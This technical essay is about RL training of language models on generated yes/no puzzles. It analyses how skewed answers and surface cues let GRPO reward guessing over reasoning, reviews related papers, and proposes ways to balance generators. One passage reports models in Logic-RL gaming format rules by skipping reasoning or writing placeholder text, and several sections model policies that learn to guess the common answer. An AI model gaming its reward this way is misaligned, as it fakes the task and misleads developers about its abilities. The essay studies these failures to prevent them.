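GRPO fades more slowly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that the plain policy gradient climbs the probability $p$ of a correct answer, while GRPO in large groups climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a policy that ignores the puzzle, $p$ is $q$ on a yes puzzle and $1-q$ on a no puzzle, so the extra factor is the same on both. The average push becomes

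$$(2c-1)\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

| Probability of answering yes | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, large groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.400 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 10.1 |

Multiplying the two middle columns by $2c-1$ gives the push for a particular generator. At the same step size, the plain gradient takes about three times as many steps as GRPO to move a policy from answering yes half the time to answering yes 95% of the time, and more than five times as many to reach 99%.

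Real groups are smaller, which weakens the effect. With 16 rollouts and $q = 0.95$, all the rollouts agree 44% of the time, and the group then contributes nothing to the update. Averaged over all possible groups, the GRPO push is about 3.3 times the plain one, instead of 4.6. Most training runs also use an optimiser that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, so a constant factor matters less than the table suggests. The pull towards the common answer still fades more slowly under GRPO than under the plain gradient.

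The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model does little to stop a policy from learning a constant guess. With the plain gradient and a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, the policy settles once its log-odds have moved by $(2c-1)/\beta$. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that GRPO was unstable on knights-and-knaves puzzles without such a penalty, and sets $\beta$ to 0.01. On a yes/no generator with only 55% yes answers ($c = 0.55$), that value would let a policy go from even odds to about 22,000 to 1 in favour of yes.

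### Balanced answers and random rewards

At $c = 0.5$ the average push is zero for every $q$, so only sampling noise moves the policy. A batch of 64 puzzles from a balanced generator typically has four yes answers too many or too few, which pushes the policy slightly in a random direction. The next batch is as likely to reverse that push as to add to it. If 55% of the answers are yes, each batch is equally noisy, but the average push is toward yes and accumulates over batches. After 25 batches, the drift from the skew is about four times the typical drift from noise.

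Noise can still leave a policy strongly favoring one answer. The steps get smaller as $q$ nears 0 or 1, so a policy that drifts there tends to stay for a long time. A model trained on balanced puzzles can therefore end up answering no nearly every time, and an auditor can't conclude from this behavior alone that the generator is skewed. Repeating the run with another seed would help distinguish skew from noise, because skew pushes every run toward the same answer.

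When a puzzle has several correct answers, training can drift towards one of them. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a toy policy with three correct outputs, all earning the same reward. Even from a uniform start, the policy concentrated on whichever correct output happened to be most common in the early samples. The drift reinforces itself because an output that appears more often receives more positive updates. A balanced yes/no generator cancels this effect on average, because yes is wrong as often as it is right.

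For a policy that ignores the puzzle, the reward on balanced yes/no data is effectively a coin flip. (The match isn't exact, since rollouts in a group that give the same answer get the same reward.) It would be natural to assume that a model can't improve under such rewards, but some models do. In Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the reward for each response was a coin flip independent of the response, which provably carries no information about which answers are correct. The researchers trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic arithmetic problems for 500 steps:

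| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Just after, 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | not compared here | 26.8 points |

The average gain of 26.8 points came entirely from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The gain also didn't persist across checkpoints from mid-training, a later training stage that uses more carefully selected text. Across twelve such checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

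Nobody has settled why this happens. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of updates favours behaviour that is already likely. Another is that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. A third is that the models had already seen the test problems, but that can't fully explain gains on newly generated ones. Mao and colleagues tested the second explanation by training two checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the responses alone don't account for the difference. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Training still raised accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but accuracy never rose above 23% without it. They conclude that random updates can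 bring out abilities the model already has.

A developer who trains on guessable puzzles and sees maths scores rise can't infer that the puzzle rewards taught the model to reason. A run with random rewards on the same puzzles, repeated over several seeds, would be a useful comparison.

### When guessing beats trying

Most models can solve some puzzles, so the practical question is whether training favours the attempt or the guess. Let $s$ be the share of puzzles a model solves when it tries, and suppose it flips a coin on the rest. Trying then earns

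$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

Always giving the common answer earns $c$. Trying earns more only if

$$s > 2c - 1$$

If 80% of the answers are yes, a model that solves fewer than 60% of the puzzles and guesses yes or no with equal probability on the rest earns less reward than it would by always answering yes.

A model can do better than always guessing the common answer by solving the puzzles it can and guessing on the rest. If it solves a fraction $s$ of the puzzles and the common answer is correct for a fraction $c$ of the others, its expected reward is $s + (1-s)c = c + (1-c)s$, which is higher than the constant guess for any $s$ above zero. But the gain is small when $c$ is high. At $c = 0.8$, each extra solved puzzle adds only 0.2 to the expected reward, compared with 0.5 on balanced data.

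| Share of the common answer | Solve rate needed if the model flips coins on the rest | Reward added per solved puzzle if it gives the common answer on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 0% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

The 0.2 comes entirely from the puzzles whose answer is no. Guessing yes is correct on the yes puzzles, and once every rollout answers yes, those groups produce zero advantage. The strategy also requires the model to detect when it has failed to solve a puzzle. A model that confidently finishes a faulty derivation will answer from that derivation instead of guessing the common answer.

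The break-even point holds for the plain policy gradient, but GRPO shifts it by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the groups are large, half the rollouts try to solve the puzzle and half just say yes, and every attempt has the same chance of success. With a solve rate of 80%, an attempt is right 90% of the time. On a yes puzzle, 95% of the group is then correct, so a wrong attempt gets an advantage of about −4.4. On a no puzzle, 45% is correct, and a correct attempt gets only about +1.1. Averaged over all the generator's puzzles, the advantage of an attempt is roughly zero. GRPO therefore reinforces trying only above a solve rate of about 80%, although trying earns more reward than saying yes once the solve rate passes 60%.

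These calculations also assume a fixed solve rate, but training may raise it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when the solve rate rises. Its main task asks whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model receives a fixed reward $b$ for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, even when that answer is wrong. It receives $r$ for answering "underivable", but only if it also lists everything that can be derived and a checker accepts the list. If the model produces a valid list with probability $p$, its average reward for attempting one is $pr$, compared with a certain $b$ for answering "derivable" without a proof.

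Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would keep attempting if $pr/b$ was above 1 at the start. They tested this on four versions of the logic task, two code models and a set of school maths problems, and no run that started above 1 collapsed. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the division moves the threshold in their setting too.

When $pr/b$ was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether attempts could improve. Control runs, called lottery runs, rewarded "underivable" at random, with the same average reward as the checker gave at the start. At 0.95, all four runs with the checker first drifted towards the unsupported verdict and then recovered, ending with the right verdict on 68–85% of underivable puzzles. All four lottery runs collapsed. In a harder version at 0.92, no checker run recovered within 160 steps, but the checker runs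 still ended at 20–47%, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs. A model slightly below the break-even point may therefore escape guessing, but only if it learns to solve puzzles fast enough.

Even runs somewhat above the threshold initially moved in the wrong direction. "Derivable" is the correct verdict on half of the puzzles, and learning to give it on those makes the model more likely to give it on the others too. In the code experiments, this nearly eliminated attempts before they recovered. A developer who stops a run at its low point could mistake the dip for a permanent collapse.

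Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, measured a similar collapse outside puzzles. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to predict from discharge summaries whether patients would return to hospital. They had balanced the two answers in the earlier supervised training, but when they didn't also balance them during reinforcement learning, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, while 22% were readmitted.

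Always answering "no readmission" scores 78%, so the break-even solve rate would be 56%. The best model averaged 64% accuracy over the two classes, a chance-corrected score of only 0.28. In the same study, the majority answer was correct 63% of the time in a task on whether papers were accepted, which puts the break-even rate at 26%. The best model's corrected score on that task was 0.66, and leaving out the balancing made almost no difference. Cases in these tasks can't be cleanly sorted into solved and guessed, but the results fit the calculation that skew does the most damage where the model can't yet do the task.

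### Large advantages for lucky answers

Even on balanced data, a guess can receive a large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) splits the probability of a correct answer into reasoning and guessing, $p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g$, just as the chance-corrected score does. If the model reasons successfully on 10% of attempts at a four-option question and guesses at random otherwise, its success rate is 32.5%, and about three in ten of its correct answers come from reasoning. With the same 10% rate on a balanced yes/no puzzle, fewer than two in ten correct answers would come from reasoning.

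Wang and colleagues highlight that when only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87. On a four-option question, 16 pure guessers would average four correct answers, so this group did worse than chance, yet its one lucky rollout gets this large weight. They call the part of the signal that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage."

However, the weight on one rollout overstates the effect on the policy. The advantages of the correct rollouts sum to 3.87 in the group with one correct rollout and to 8 in the evenly split group. A large weight on a rare correct answer can also help when the generator is skewed. If the policy nearly always answers yes, the one correct rollout on a puzzle whose answer is no may be the only one in which the policy worked out the answer.

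Wang and colleagues also looked for guessable answers in MATH-7.5K, a training set of maths problems with free-form answers. Of the 7,399 problems whose answers they could extract, they classed 55.95% as bounded, meaning that a random answer of the right type would be correct at least about 0.5% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the problems have a whole number from −10 to 10 as the answer, where a random guess is right 4.76% of the time. Almost as many have a whole number outside that range but within 100 of zero, where a random guess is right 0.5% of the time. The bounded share falls from 69.2% at the easiest level to 45.9% at the hardest.

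An answer with 201 possibilities is hard to guess, even though it is labeled "bounded". A guesser who knows what type of answer to give would be right about 1.5% of the time over the whole set, based on the average of the categories' guess rates weighted by size. Always answering 2 scores 2.69%. The paper also gives a score of 20.6% for picking uniformly among the ten most common answers, but that must be the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten. Picking one of them at random would be right about 2% of the time. Guessing is therefore a much smaller problem here than in a yes/no generator.

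Their remedy, SignBalance, fixes the advantage of every correct rollout at 1. If a group has $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong rollouts, each wrong one gets $-n^+/n^-$, so that the two sides cancel. With 16 rollouts:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | SignBalance, correct | SignBalance, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1 | −0.07 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +1 | −15 |

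They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on MATH and tested it on eight maths benchmarks, four of which they classed as having bounded answers. Three of those four are multiple-choice. These are some of the scores:

| Method | Average of eight | MATH-500 | AQuA | SAT-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.24 | 56.60 | 29.53 | 65.62 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 55.40 | 36.22 | 71.88 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 53.60 | 35.43 | 71.88 |

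SignBalance had the highest average, but it did worse than GRPO on MATH-500, where guessing barely helps. It led DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping and sampling, by only 0.34 points. DAPO still scales advantages within each group, yet it did about as well on the benchmarks with bounded answers, so the gain may not come from removing the spurious advantage. Some of the tests are also small. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test has 64 questions, so SignBalance would have gained only four correct answers over GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a harder set of benchmarks, SignBalance led GRPO by 43.78 to 42.80.

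The experiment is also an indirect test of the theory, because the model trained on free-form answers and never earned reward for guessing a letter. In one example, the GRPO-trained model correctly found that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107, but then chose option B instead of the correct option, C. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a learned shortcut in choosing letters. It could equally be a small model's difficulty in matching its result to an option.

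SignBalance still gives a correct guess the same reward as a correct derivation. Its advantages are GRPO's multiplied by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, so within a group it changes only their scale. This gives less weight to groups with few correct rollouts and more to groups with many.

This could backfire on a yes/no generator. For a policy that ignores the puzzle, the average push in large groups becomes

$$cq - (1-c)(1-q)$$

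At $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.95$ this is 0.75, while GRPO's push is 0.13. On balanced answers it equals $q - \tfrac12$, so the policy moves further towards whichever answer it already prefers, while GRPO's average push is zero. Wang and colleagues didn't train on yes/no puzzles, so nobody knows how much this matters once a model can solve some of them. A developer should test the effect before using SignBalance on a generator of yes/no puzzles.

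### Why outcome rewards can still favour reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer a more hopeful argument. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a response with correct reasoning has the correct answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for a response with faulty or incomplete reasoning. If a share $p_c$ of the responses to a puzzle contains correct reasoning, the average advantages in a large group are

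$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

for correct and faulty reasoning respectively, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative. GRPO then makes correct reasoning more common, even though the verifier never looks at it. Lucky guesses get rewarded, but unlucky ones get penalised, and on average the penalties win.

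A high guessing baseline raises $\beta$ and narrows the gap. The table assumes that 10% of responses use correct reasoning and always reach the correct answer, and that the rest choose an option at random.

| Possible answers | $\alpha - \beta$ | Average advantage, correct reasoning | Average advantage, guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically unlimited | 1.00 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 8 | 0.88 | +1.93 | −0.21 |
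| 4 | 0.75 | +1.44 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.90 | −0.10 |

On yes/no puzzles, reasoning still earns more reward on average than guessing, but training discourages guessing less than a third as much as it does on open-ended puzzles. The training signal is also noisier because half the guesses receive a positive advantage.

Skewed answers cause a worse problem, because the argument holds only if $\alpha > \beta$ on each puzzle. If the model guesses by always saying yes, $\beta$ is 1 on every puzzle whose answer is yes. Correct reasoning can at best match that, and does worse if it occasionally slips at the end. At $c = 0.8$, the condition therefore fails on four puzzles in five, and reasoning has the advantage only on puzzles whose answer is no.

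The argument also groups every imperfect derivation with guesses. A model that starts training with serious but error-filled attempts produces few responses with fully correct reasoning. If those attempts reach the right answer half the time and the common answer is right 80% of the time, training favours guessing the common answer, and the model may stop attempting derivations before it learns to reason correctly.

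Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail and that training may then reinforce faulty reasoning. They looked for the predicted effect while training a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 maths problems, using a smaller model to judge the reasoning. Among correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the start and kept rising. After 180 steps the model got most of the easier training problems right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning when guesses are rarely rewarded. The training answers were whole numbers rather than yes or no, so the experiment didn't test the case where $\beta$ is high.

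Multiple-choice training gives some idea of that case. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on the same questions with different numbers of options, then tested them on ten-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% after training with two options, 56.2% with four and 58.6% with ten. Qwen2-7B scored 46.7%, 48.6% and 50.1%. A narrowing gap would produce this trend, but Guo and colleagues attribute most of it to the mismatch in the number of options between training and testing. Models also did worse when trained with more options than the test had, which lower odds of guessing correctly can't explain.

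They also varied the wrong option while keeping the number of options at two. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% with the least tempting wrong option and 47.0% with the most tempting. A coin flip would be right half the time in both cases, but a model can reject an implausible option without working out the answer. So $\beta$ can be much higher than one divided by the number of options, just as a cue in a generated puzzle can help a guesser score higher than it would by always giving the same answer.

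### What happened on knights and knaves

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven people. They trained it for 3,600 steps with REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to GRPO. An answer scored 2 points if it identified every person correctly and −1.5 if it got anyone wrong, while a missing or unreadable answer scored −2. Correct formatting added 1 point and incorrect formatting subtracted 1.

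Early versions of the format rules let the model take shortcuts. It sometimes skipped the reasoning section and answered directly, or guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning. It also filled the section by repeating the question or writing a phrase such as "thinking process here". Xie and colleagues tightened the rules until each tag had to appear exactly once and in order, with genuine reasoning in between. They don't report how common each shortcut was or run a comparison to show what caused it. The answer reward gave the model some reason to guess, since a wrong answer scored half a point higher than no answer.

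With the stricter rules, accuracy rose at every size:

| People | Uniform guess | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 11% | 92% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 2% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1% | 67% |

Guessing would score far below the model's results on larger puzzles, and the model was not trained on puzzles with two or eight people. Over the first 1,000 training steps, its responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. Its scores on two mathematics competitions also rose, by a relative 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC.

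Guessing rarely earns a reward on puzzles of this size because the scoring is all-or-nothing. The model also started at 40% on three-person puzzles, well above the rate for uniform guessing, so from the first training step it earned more by trying to solve them than by guessing. On a generator where 80% of the answers are yes, a model with the same 40% solve rate would at first earn more by always answering yes.

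## Balancing answers in the generator

The most direct way to fix a skewed generator is to make it produce each answer equally often. The developer can discard excess puzzles with the common answer, choose the answer before building the puzzle, or, with more work, fill a quota for each combination of answer and cue. Any of these will lower the score from always guessing the same answer, but cues are much harder to remove.

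### Discarding surplus puzzles

The least effort is to leave the generator alone and drop puzzles with the common answer until the two answers are even. If a share $q$ of the draws has the rare answer, then $N$ balanced puzzles require about

$$\frac{N}{2q}$$

draws, because $N/2$ of them must have the rare answer. At $q = 5\%$ this comes to $10N$. The program has to solve every puzzle before it can decide what to drop, but a dropped puzzle costs no rollouts, which are usually the expensive part.

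*StepWiser* (2025) uses this method in reinforcement learning. It trains a model to judge whether reasoning steps are correct, gives a reward of 1 when the judgment matches the label, and drops surplus examples until both labels are equally common.

Capping the common answer can leave long runs of puzzles with the same answer. Suppose the author wants 1,000 puzzles, the rare answer makes up 5% of draws, and the program stops accepting the common answer once it has 500. It reaches that cap after about 526 draws, with only about 26 rare ones accepted, so the last 474 or so puzzles in the file all have the rare answer. The author should shuffle the file before training, or balance each batch separately.

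Discarding at random within an answer also leaves every cue as informative as before. A guesser who reads cue $z$ on the balanced puzzles scores

$$\frac12 \sum_z \max\big(P(z \mid \text{yes}),\, P(z \mid \text{no})\big)$$

and neither probability changes when the program drops yes puzzles at random.

Cycle questions about ten-node graphs with $p = 0.5$ are an extreme case. At most about one of these graphs in 30,000 has no cycle, so $N$ balanced questions would take at least 15,000$N$ draws. Balancing lowers the score of a constant guess to 50%, but answering yes whenever a graph has ten or more edges still scores above 99.99%. Lowering $p$ before balancing takes far fewer draws. At $p = 0.2$, 28% of graphs have no cycle, so about 1.8$N$ draws are enough, though the number of edges still helps predict the answer.

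### Choosing the answer first

A program that picks the answer and then builds a puzzle to match wastes no draws on surplus answers. For questions about whether an edge is present, this takes three steps:

1. Draw a random graph that has at least one edge and at least one missing edge.
2. Flip a coin.
3. On heads, ask about a randomly chosen edge. On tails, ask about a randomly chosen pair of nodes with no edge between them.

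For any graph, the answer is now yes exactly half the time, so the number of edges no longer helps predict it. Guessing from density, which used to score 3/4, now scores 1/2.

The choice of nodes can still reveal the answer. In a star graph, one node (the hub) has an edge to every other node, and there are no other edges. If the question is whether two nodes share an edge, the answer is yes exactly when one of them is the hub, so a guesser who checks only for the hub is always right.

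Random graphs have a weaker version of the same cue. With ten nodes and $p = 0.2$, a solver that answers yes when the two nodes together appear at least four times in the edge list scores about 70%. The models that Wang and colleagues tested on path questions seemed to rely on this kind of count, although a person would find it easier to look for the edge.

Swapping edges removes the cue. The puzzle author picks two edges, $ab$ and $cd$, on four different nodes, where $ac$ and $bd$ are both missing. The author replaces them with $ac$ and $bd$, then asks whether $ab$ is an edge, once for the old graph and once for the new one. The answer changes from yes to no, but every node appears as often as before. The two graphs are a matched pair, like the satisfiability formulas that differ in one literal. In a star graph, all edges share a node, so the swap is impossible and the author has to leave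 such graphs out.

More elaborate puzzles have more features that can give away the answer. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a generator of linear equations that starts from a known solution and disguises it by combining the equations at random. It then adds a contradictory equation to some systems, leaving them with no solution, and removes equations from others, leaving them with many. If the original system has as many equations as unknowns, counting the equations and unknowns is enough to tell which kind it is. In the printed example, the question asks for X2, but there are only two equations, neither of which contains X2, and the answer is "Multiple solutions".

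An author could avoid this by replacing equations instead, which keeps the number of equations the same. Replacing one equation with a combination of the others gives many solutions, and then changing the constant in that combination gives none.

The same collection has a task that asks whether two lists contain the same elements. A setting controls the share of True answers. To make a False example, the program adds, removes or replaces elements. If half of the answers are True and each False example has one change, with the three kinds of change equally common, then a model can score 83% just by comparing the lengths of the lists.

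A third task asks whether a set of axioms is enough to prove a theorem. Puzzles whose answer is True list a minimal set of axioms, so an axiom that looks irrelevant suggests the answer is False. Adding irrelevant axioms to some True puzzles would weaken this cue without changing their answers.

Building from the answer can also produce wrong answers, because a later step may change what the program planted. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning Core*, audited two other collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine generators from SynLogic, another collection of logic puzzles. Several of the faulty programs start from the answer:

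- Reasoning Gym's mahjong task picks an outcome, then a card to produce it, but doesn't always check whether a higher-priority rule now applies.
- Its Go task plants a capturing move and then adds a random stone. It checks that the move is still legal, but not that it still captures anything.
- SynLogic's futoshiki task fills a grid with numbers and then places inequality signs at random, without looking at the numbers. With the default four signs, only one stored solution in 16 satisfies them all.

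The audit wasn't blind, and the auditors maintain a rival collection that they had already corrected, but the faults they report are specific and anyone can check them in the code. The safeguard is to test the finished puzzle rather than assume it has the intended answer. For example, one of Sileo and colleagues' own tasks, on causal reasoning, adds extra edges to a graph only if they leave that answer unchanged.

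### Quotas for each answer and cue

When the author can't remove a known cue from the construction, the remaining option is to balance the answers separately for each value of the cue. For example, if half of the path questions use ten-node graphs with $p = 0.1$ and half use ten-node graphs with $p = 0.3$, the answer is yes for 23% of the sparse graphs and 90% of the dense ones.

| | No balancing | Equal answers overall | Equal answers at each density |
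|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| Yes if dense, no if sparse | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Draws per puzzle kept | 1 | 1.15 | 3.6 |

Balancing the answers overall hardly affects someone who guesses from density. Balancing at each density defeats that guess, at about three times the cost.

The following function fills such quotas. Its `key` argument is a function that returns a puzzle's cell, for example the combination of its answer, difficulty level and number of edges.

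```python
import random

def fill_quotas(draw, key, quota, max_draws):
    left, kept = dict(quota), []
    for _ in range(max_draws):
        puzzle = draw()
        cell = key(puzzle)
        if left.get(cell, 0) > 0:
            left[cell] -= 1
            kept.append(puzzle)
        if not any(left.values()):
            break
    random.shuffle(kept)
    return kept, {c: n for c, n in left.items() if n > 0}
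```

The second value it returns lists the quotas it couldn't fill. If "no, dense" is short of puzzles, the author should also drop the matching "yes, dense" puzzles so that the cue doesn't come back.

The number of cells grows quickly as cues are added. Two answers, five difficulty levels and one cue with ten values make 100 cells, and two more such cues raise the total to 10,000. Some combinations will be so rare that the program almost never draws them.

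### Rule counts in generated logic problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on how far balancing can go. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to answer True or False depending on whether a further statement about Alice follows. They also showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem needing up to ten steps.

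They wrote two generators, either of which can produce any problem of this type. The rules-first generator draws facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The labels-first generator decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Each supplied 560,000 problems, spread evenly over depths from zero to six steps of reasoning. The table shows BERT's accuracy at three of these depths:

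| Training problems | Test problems | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

If a model had learned to reason, its accuracy wouldn't depend on which program generated the problem. Training on both kinds of problem together didn't remove this dependence. The model trained this way scored 95.6% at six steps on the mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of the labels-first problems that usually had more alternative proofs.

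Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer True. In the rules-first data, True is the more common answer for problems with more than 40 rules, and it is correct for 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. The labels-first data has the same tendency in a slightly different form, so choosing the answers first did not remove the cue.

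They then balanced the rules-first answers at each rule count. Dropping as few problems as possible would have kept 6,822 of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules, but only 339 of the 2,322 with 80 rules. To preserve the original mix of rule counts, they generated ten times as many problems as they needed, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. They balanced only up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of the data. Going up to 110 would have required generating over 100 times as many problems as they needed.

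Training on the balanced data raised BERT's accuracy on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. If half of those answers are True, the chance-corrected score rose from about 0.15 to 0.36. Removing one cue therefore helped a good deal, but the model was still far from solving these problems.

Another comparison tests whether BERT had been using the rule count. At six steps, the model trained on unbalanced data fell from 95.5% on the original problems to 88.3% on the balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues write that only the use of rule counts can explain this drop. That seems slightly too strong, because balancing also keeps proportionally more False problems with many rules, and these may be harder. The model trained on balanced data also dropped, from 97.0% to 94.4%. This 2.6-point drop roughly indicates how much harder the balanced problems are, which leaves between four and five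 points of the first model's drop to be explained by its use of the rule count.

Other cues remain, including the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Combining them makes the answer more predictable and balancing more expensive:

| Problems with | Share True | Draws needed per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a certain average rule length | 97.5% | 20 |
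| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The last column is the $1/(2q)$ from before, and other combinations may be worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is infeasible, and the numbers support this for discarding. Matched pairs avoid the need to discard more and more problems, because two problems that share their facts, rule lengths and rule count are balanced on all three at once. But each pair still requires an edit that changes the answer without introducing a new cue.

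The study's relevance to current training is less certain because BERT learned from labelled answers and predicted each answer in a single pass, without being able to write out a derivation. A model that writes out its reasoning can apply the rules one at a time, and reinforcement learning may reward it for doing so. However, the cues are in the problems themselves, so any model could use them.

### Balancing in existing collections

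Dataset builders balanced answers well before language models trained on puzzles. CLEVR, a 2017 collection of generated questions about simple rendered scenes, used rejection sampling to even out the answers within each type of question. VQA v2, also from 2017, asks about photographs and pairs a photograph with a similar one that has a different answer to the same question. A guess based on the question alone can therefore be right for at most one of the two.

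*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026), the second paper of that name, has the clearest balancing rule among puzzle collections. A task's author can declare a "balancing key", usually the answer, and the program caps how often each value of the key may appear in a batch. The description doesn't restrict the key to answers, so it could presumably combine an answer with a cue. A cap guarantees an even split only if it is tight. With yes-or-no answers and a cap of 70%, a batch can still be 70% yes.

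A few months later, Sileo and colleagues published a checklist that goes further. They ask authors to look for dominant answers, and for simple baselines that beat chance using only the most common answer or the prompt's wording, length or formatting. Authors who find any should rebalance the answers, remove the cue or drop that version of the task. They have to do this check themselves. The automatic tests that come with every generator catch empty prompts and broken scorers, but Sileo and colleagues warn that passing them doesn't show that a task resists shortcuts.

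Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem in a task on Hamiltonian paths, which visit every node of a graph exactly once. Their program plants such a path and adds random edges, and the model has to find a Hamiltonian path in the resulting graph. Since every graph has one, the answer to a yes/no version of the task would always be yes.

A generator should balance how often each answer is correct, which can require an uneven split between solvable and unsolvable puzzles. In Reasoning Gym's shortest-path task, every unsolvable grid has the answer "infeasible", so an even split would let a model score 50% by always giving that answer. If 90% of the grids are solvable, the share that the library's sample configuration sets for one task, the same strategy scores 10%. A few unsolvable grids are enough to stop the model from assuming that a route always exists.

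### When an even split causes problems

Dropping surplus puzzles to balance the answers shifts the mix towards the settings that produce the rare answer, as it would have done to the problems with 80 rules. The author can correct this by fixing the share of each difficulty level in advance and generating the extra puzzles needed to fill each level. This won't help much if a level hardly ever produces one of the answers, because the few examples are likely to be unusual. Unsatisfiable formulas at low clause densities may have this problem. It is probably better to leave such a level out, or to ask a different question there.

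The two answers often differ in difficulty, which is a more awkward problem. Finding a path, for example, is usually easier than ruling out every path. The model in the earlier example finds 70% of the paths that exist and answers no when its search fails. In a balanced set of 100 puzzles, its search fails on 65, and 50 of these have no path, so answering no is right 77% of the time. If the model improves and finds 90% of the paths, this figure rises to 91%. So even with a balanced generator, the puzzles that the model can't solve are skewed toward no, and the skew grows as the model improves.

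If the developer raised the share of yes puzzles to 77%, a model that finds 70% of the paths would fail on equal numbers of yes and no puzzles, so answering no after a failed search would be right only half the time. But always answering yes would then score 77%. No single split holds both guesses to 50%, so an even split is a compromise, and the developer should report accuracy on yes and no puzzles separately.

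A model trained on evenly balanced answers may also misjudge settings where one answer is more common, such as checking reasoning for errors. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses a benchmark of reasoning steps to be marked correct or incorrect, and in the sets of past examples it gives to models, between 66% and 95% of the steps are correct. Suppose a model trained on an even mix correctly identifies 90% of correct steps and 90% of incorrect ones. Given 1,000 steps of which 950 are correct, it would flag 45 of the 50 errors along with 95 correct steps. Only about a third of the steps it flagged would be errors, compared with 90% on the even mix.

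This matters for a model that will work as a judge, and its developer can correct for it by adjusting the threshold for raising a warning. It matters much less for puzzles, because the base rate is useful only to someone who is unsure of the answer, and the training is meant to make the model work the answer out.

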